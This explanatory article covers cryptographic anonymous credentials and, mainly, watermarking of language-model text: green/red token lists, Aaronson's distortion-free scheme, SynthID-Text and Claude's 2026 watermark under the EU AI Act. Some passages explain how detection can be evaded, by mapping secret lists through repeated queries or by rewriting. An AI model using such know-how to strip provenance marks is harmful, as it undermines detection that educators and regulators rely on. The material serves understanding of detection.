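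*zk-Cookies* (Frolov, Triedman and Miers, October 2025) applies these ideas to the sharing and theft of credentials. If an adult can prove her age anonymously, she could lend the credential to any number of teenagers without a website noticing. Websites normally catch this kind of fraud by collecting data on each user's location, browser and page views. With zk-Cookies, the data stays in the user's browser, which proves in zero knowledge that the data passes the website's tests. The simplest version takes less than 200 milliseconds per update. The team also built a prototype that verifies age from documents such as passports.

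*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) brings anonymous moderation to group chats. Members can post under as many pseudonyms as they like, and nobody can link the pseudonyms to each other. A member who breaks the group's rules can lose the ability to post anonymously. Making a proof for every message would slow down a live chat, so the software does the slow part in advance. Thomas and colleagues have integrated the system into Signal and Slack.

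### Who issues credentials and who moderates

The main objection to these systems is that someone still has to issue the credentials and decide on the penalties. The digital rights group EFF warns that authoritarian governments could pressure an issuer to cut off a user's access to online services. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi argue that credentials from central authorities risk excluding people and creating new points of control.

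The issuer matters because a ban achieves little if Alice can open another account. Shih and colleagues offer two options. The issuer could check each person's real identity and allow one account each. It could then refuse Alice an account, and would know if she had one, but not what she posted. Alternatively, it could let anyone join but restrict new accounts until they earn a good reputation, as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange does. That avoids identity checks, but a persistent troll could keep opening new accounts. The Maryland dissertation *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* describes zk-creds, which Miers also worked on and which creates anonymous credentials from existing government documents. It needs no new issuer but still relies on governments, and it would not help people without documents.

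The cryptography in these papers limits what moderators can learn and stops outsiders from imposing penalties, but it cannot ensure that moderators' decisions are fair. In *Wispy*, a student paper from the group-chat project, Shroyer notes that a malicious moderator could ban honest members to narrow down who is writing. In a group of ten, banning eight from anonymous posting would leave only two possible authors. Writing style can also reveal who wrote a message.

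Shih and colleagues leave the choice of moderation policy to others. In their ethics statement they wrote, "Our goal here is simply to provide more options." But they call anonymity "essential for free speech and expressing dissent", while accepting that platforms need ways to deal with abuse. Frolov, Triedman and Miers wrote that large-scale use of anonymous credentials "seems inevitable", because of age-verification laws and the need to tell people from bots. Miers has also discussed the subject on his own as a guest on the podcast Zero Knowledge, where he talked about banning people without identifying them, stolen accounts and age checks.

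Miers's research suggests that he sees room for some regulation in financial privacy. The bibliography *Ian Miers* includes a 2016 paper, "Accountable Privacy for Decentralized Anonymous Payments". His current project with Leonidas Lampropoulos covers private payment systems with protections against money laundering, according to Maryland Today's *NSF Award Funds Research in Privacy-Protecting Computing*. Miers says on his homepage that his work has been "denounced in at least two op-eds", but he does not identify them.

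## Watermarking language model output

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Miers and five Maryland colleagues proposed a way to watermark a language model's writing with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but an algorithm can detect. Their paper, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023), describes several uses, including catching students who cheat and keeping machine-written text out of the data that trains future models.

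According to the University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, Miers wrote the paper with another cryptographer, Jonathan Katz, and four machine-learning researchers: Tom Goldstein, who directs the university's machine learning centre; the postdoctoral scholar Jonas Geiping; and the doctoral students John Kirchenbauer and Yuxin Wen. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

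There is no readily available first-hand account of how the six came to work together or what Miers contributed. A note on the paper credits Kirchenbauer and Geiping with equal contributions. The cryptographers may have supplied the ideas about secret keys, but nothing on record confirms it. Neither Katz nor Miers co-wrote the follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024).

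### Green and red lists

A language model writes one token at a time. A token here is a word or a piece of a word, and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency tokens. At each step the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermark adds some steps before the draw:

1. Hash the preceding token, and use the result as the starting point for a random number generator. The same starting point always gives the same numbers.
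2. Use those numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. Add a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.

Goldstein gave an example in TRAILS's *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written By AI*, a press article that a Maryland research institute reposted. After the word "beautiful", the algorithm might put "flower" on the green list and "orchid" on the red list. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so adding a bonus of δ = 2 to the score of "flower" multiplies its odds over "orchid" by e², or about 7.4. If these were the only candidates and were equally likely before the bonus, the model would choose "flower" about 88% of the time.

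To check a text, a detector rebuilds the lists from the words on the page and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model or the user's prompt. Someone who knows nothing about the lists should use green tokens at a rate of about γ, and the test measures how far a text exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the expected number, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

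In the paper's opening example, a model wrote 36 tokens with γ = 0.25, and 28 of them were green. A human writer would be expected to use 9. Dividing the surplus of 19 by the standard deviation of √6.75, or about 2.6, gives a z of about 7.3, though the paper prints 7.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion, using an approximation that works poorly for short texts. An exact calculation with the same counts gives about 5 in 100 billion, which is nearly a thousand times higher but still negligible.

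### Predictable text

The researchers first considered banning red tokens altogether. That makes detection easy, but it can ruin a sentence. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and a ban would force the model to write something else whenever "Obama" was red.

A bonus avoids most of this damage. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and "Obama" is red while all the alternatives are green. With a bonus of δ = 2, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The model still almost always writes the right name, but that word adds nothing to the watermark. Text mostly made of such words is hard to watermark. It is also hard to attribute by any method, because a person and a machine would complete "The quick brown fox" the same way.

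The team tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. They had it continue the openings of news-like web texts, producing about 500 continuations of around 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5, a bonus of δ = 2 and a detection threshold of z = 4, the test detected the watermark in 98.4% of them. Detection fell to 76.7% with a bonus of 1 and rose to 99.6% with a bonus of 5, though a larger bonus may also distort the text more.

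If none of the words had been predictable, about 176 of the 200 tokens would have been green. Some were predictable, so the average was 159.5, but a text needed only about 128 to cross the threshold. Most of the failures were highly predictable texts. One, with a z of −1.13, was a sports article that the model had reproduced almost word for word. When the team excluded the most predictable quarter of the samples, the test detected the watermark in all the rest.

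In theory, a threshold of z = 4 wrongly flags 3 human texts in 100,000. The experiment could not confirm that rate because it used only about 500 human texts, which would be expected to produce no false alarms. The team saw at most one in any run. The theory also assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, which is not true of repetitive writing because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour.

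### The secret key

If the hash function and the random number generator are public, anyone can check a text. But anyone who wants to avoid detection can also see which words are red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore described a private version, which replaces the public hash with a pseudorandom function, the kind of keyed function that produces serial numbers in Zerocash:

seed = F_K(the preceding h tokens)

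K is the secret key, and the seed determines the lists.

The drawback is that only the key holder can test a text. Everyone else must send the text to the key holder's server and trust the answer. Each answer also reveals a little information. Someone who submitted enough slightly different texts could work out the lists, so the key holder has to watch for suspicious queries. Basing each list on more tokens (a larger h) makes this much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000, mapping every list would take 2.5 billion tokens of queries if h is 1, and 125 trillion if h is 2. But a larger h also makes the watermark more fragile, and the researchers suggested 2 or 3 for this basic design.

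### Watermarks and trained classifiers

Most AI detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples of human and machine writing and judge which kind a new text resembles. Their big advantage over watermarks is that they do not need the cooperation of the company whose model wrote the text. Goldstein acknowledged that watermarking would succeed only if companies such as OpenAI agreed on a standard.

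OpenAI released its own classifier on January 31, 2023. It labeled human writing as AI-written 9% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Inside the post-ChatGPT scramble to create AI essay detectors* (2023). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about nine students in a class of 100 who had all written their own essays. If the Maryland test's theoretical false positive rate is right, it would flag one student in about every 330 such classes. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a notice on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

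Miers also objected to the classifier as unfair. His profile on Qwoted, a website that lists expert sources for journalists, quotes him calling it "a sort of black box that nobody in the disciplinary process entirely understands". He added that it can't provide evidence and "You can't cross examine it." The profile does not name the article in which the remark first appeared, and a search did not find it. Tomáš Foltýnek, an expert on academic integrity at Masaryk University, made a similar point to Times Higher Education. In a plagiarism case, a teacher can compare the essay with the work it supposedly copied, but AI detection offers no source document, so "the student cannot defend themselves".

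A public watermark test partly answers Miers's objection. The accuser can state how many green tokens the essay has and how many to expect by chance, and the student can repeat the count. If the test uses a secret key, the statistics are just as clear, but the result is harder to challenge because the student has to trust the company that ran the test.

### Leaving the probabilities unchanged

The green list makes some words more likely than they would be without the watermark. A distortion-free watermark instead leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

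The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised such a scheme while working at OpenAI in autumn 2022, before the Maryland paper came out. He recalled in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he gave many talks about it but never published a paper. He believes it was the first proposal for watermarking a language model.

The scheme changes how the model makes its random draw. For each candidate token, a pseudorandom function takes the secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the largest value of

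r^(1/p)

where p is the token's ordinary probability. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, this simply means picking the one with the larger r. When the probabilities differ, the formula favours likelier words by exactly the right amount, so that a word with a probability of 30% wins under 30% of keys.

The watermark is in the values of r, which average one half in human writing because people choose words without knowing their r values. When a model chooses between two equally likely words, the chosen word's r averages two-thirds, and with ten equally likely words it averages ten-elevenths. Someone with the key can recompute r for each token in a text and check for more high values than human writing would have. As in the Maryland scheme, predictable words don't help detection, because a word that is the only possible choice is selected whatever its r.

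The qualification "averaged over all possible keys" matters because a company may use one key for a long time. With a fixed key, the same few words always produce the same values of r, and someone who requested many answers might notice the repetition. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, kept the probabilities unchanged across many words, but only up to a maximum amount of generated text. Aaronson credits Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir with a stronger property, "true cryptographic indistinguishability", which means that no feasible test can tell watermarked text from ordinary text without the key.

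Google DeepMind published a related method, SynthID-Text, in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini models. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, then picks one through a kind of knockout tournament decided by pseudorandom scores. *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, a journal editorial that the University of Maryland reposted, called the work "an important milestone" but noted that the approach was not new.

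### Claude and the European rule

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, part of a family of approaches that began with Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Aaronson gives the same history. Claude's watermark therefore does not derive from the Maryland green lists, although both use the preceding words to make choices that a detector can reconstruct.

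Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The technical methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market have a transition period, which the law firm Sidley expected to end on December 2. Anthropic and about 190 other organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they may use to show compliance if the European Commission and the EU's AI Board assess it favourably.

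Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders rejected his watermarking scheme mainly because they feared losing customers to rivals that did not watermark. A legal duty on every company reduces that fear. But OpenAI's marking still focused mainly on images and audio in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

Some users objected that a watermark must make the writing worse. John Gruber, a technology blogger, could not see how a signal in the choice of words could avoid "affecting the meaning of the prose". The objection partly applies to green lists, which favour certain words. Aaronson replies that a model's answer is a random draw even without a watermark, from a huge number of versions that are nearly all about equally good. A distortion-free watermark changes the source of the randomness and does not tend to choose worse versions.

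The available tests support him. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports the same from its internal testing, though it has an interest in reassuring its customers and gave no figures.

Anthropic says a detected watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. If Claude only lightly proofreads a text, it may contribute too few words for the watermark to be detected. Code usually carries less of the watermark than prose because much of it has to be exact. Rewriting can remove such watermarks, and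 Aaronson cites a theoretical result suggesting that no language model watermark can be foolproof.

The mark also raises a privacy question. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user or an organisation. This is a choice, because the technique allows more information to be embedded. Aaronson thinks a watermark could also record which model wrote the text and "maybe a few bits of additional information". One of his readers predicted that companies would eventually add user IDs.

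Anthropic keeps its key secret, and most people cannot check a text for the watermark. As of early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described detection as a "private preview" for eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions, with wider access planned. In August, Aaronson had understood that anyone would be able to check a text. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted that AI companies generally control their detectors and keys tightly. A university could therefore gain access to the detector while a student it accuses cannot run the same test.
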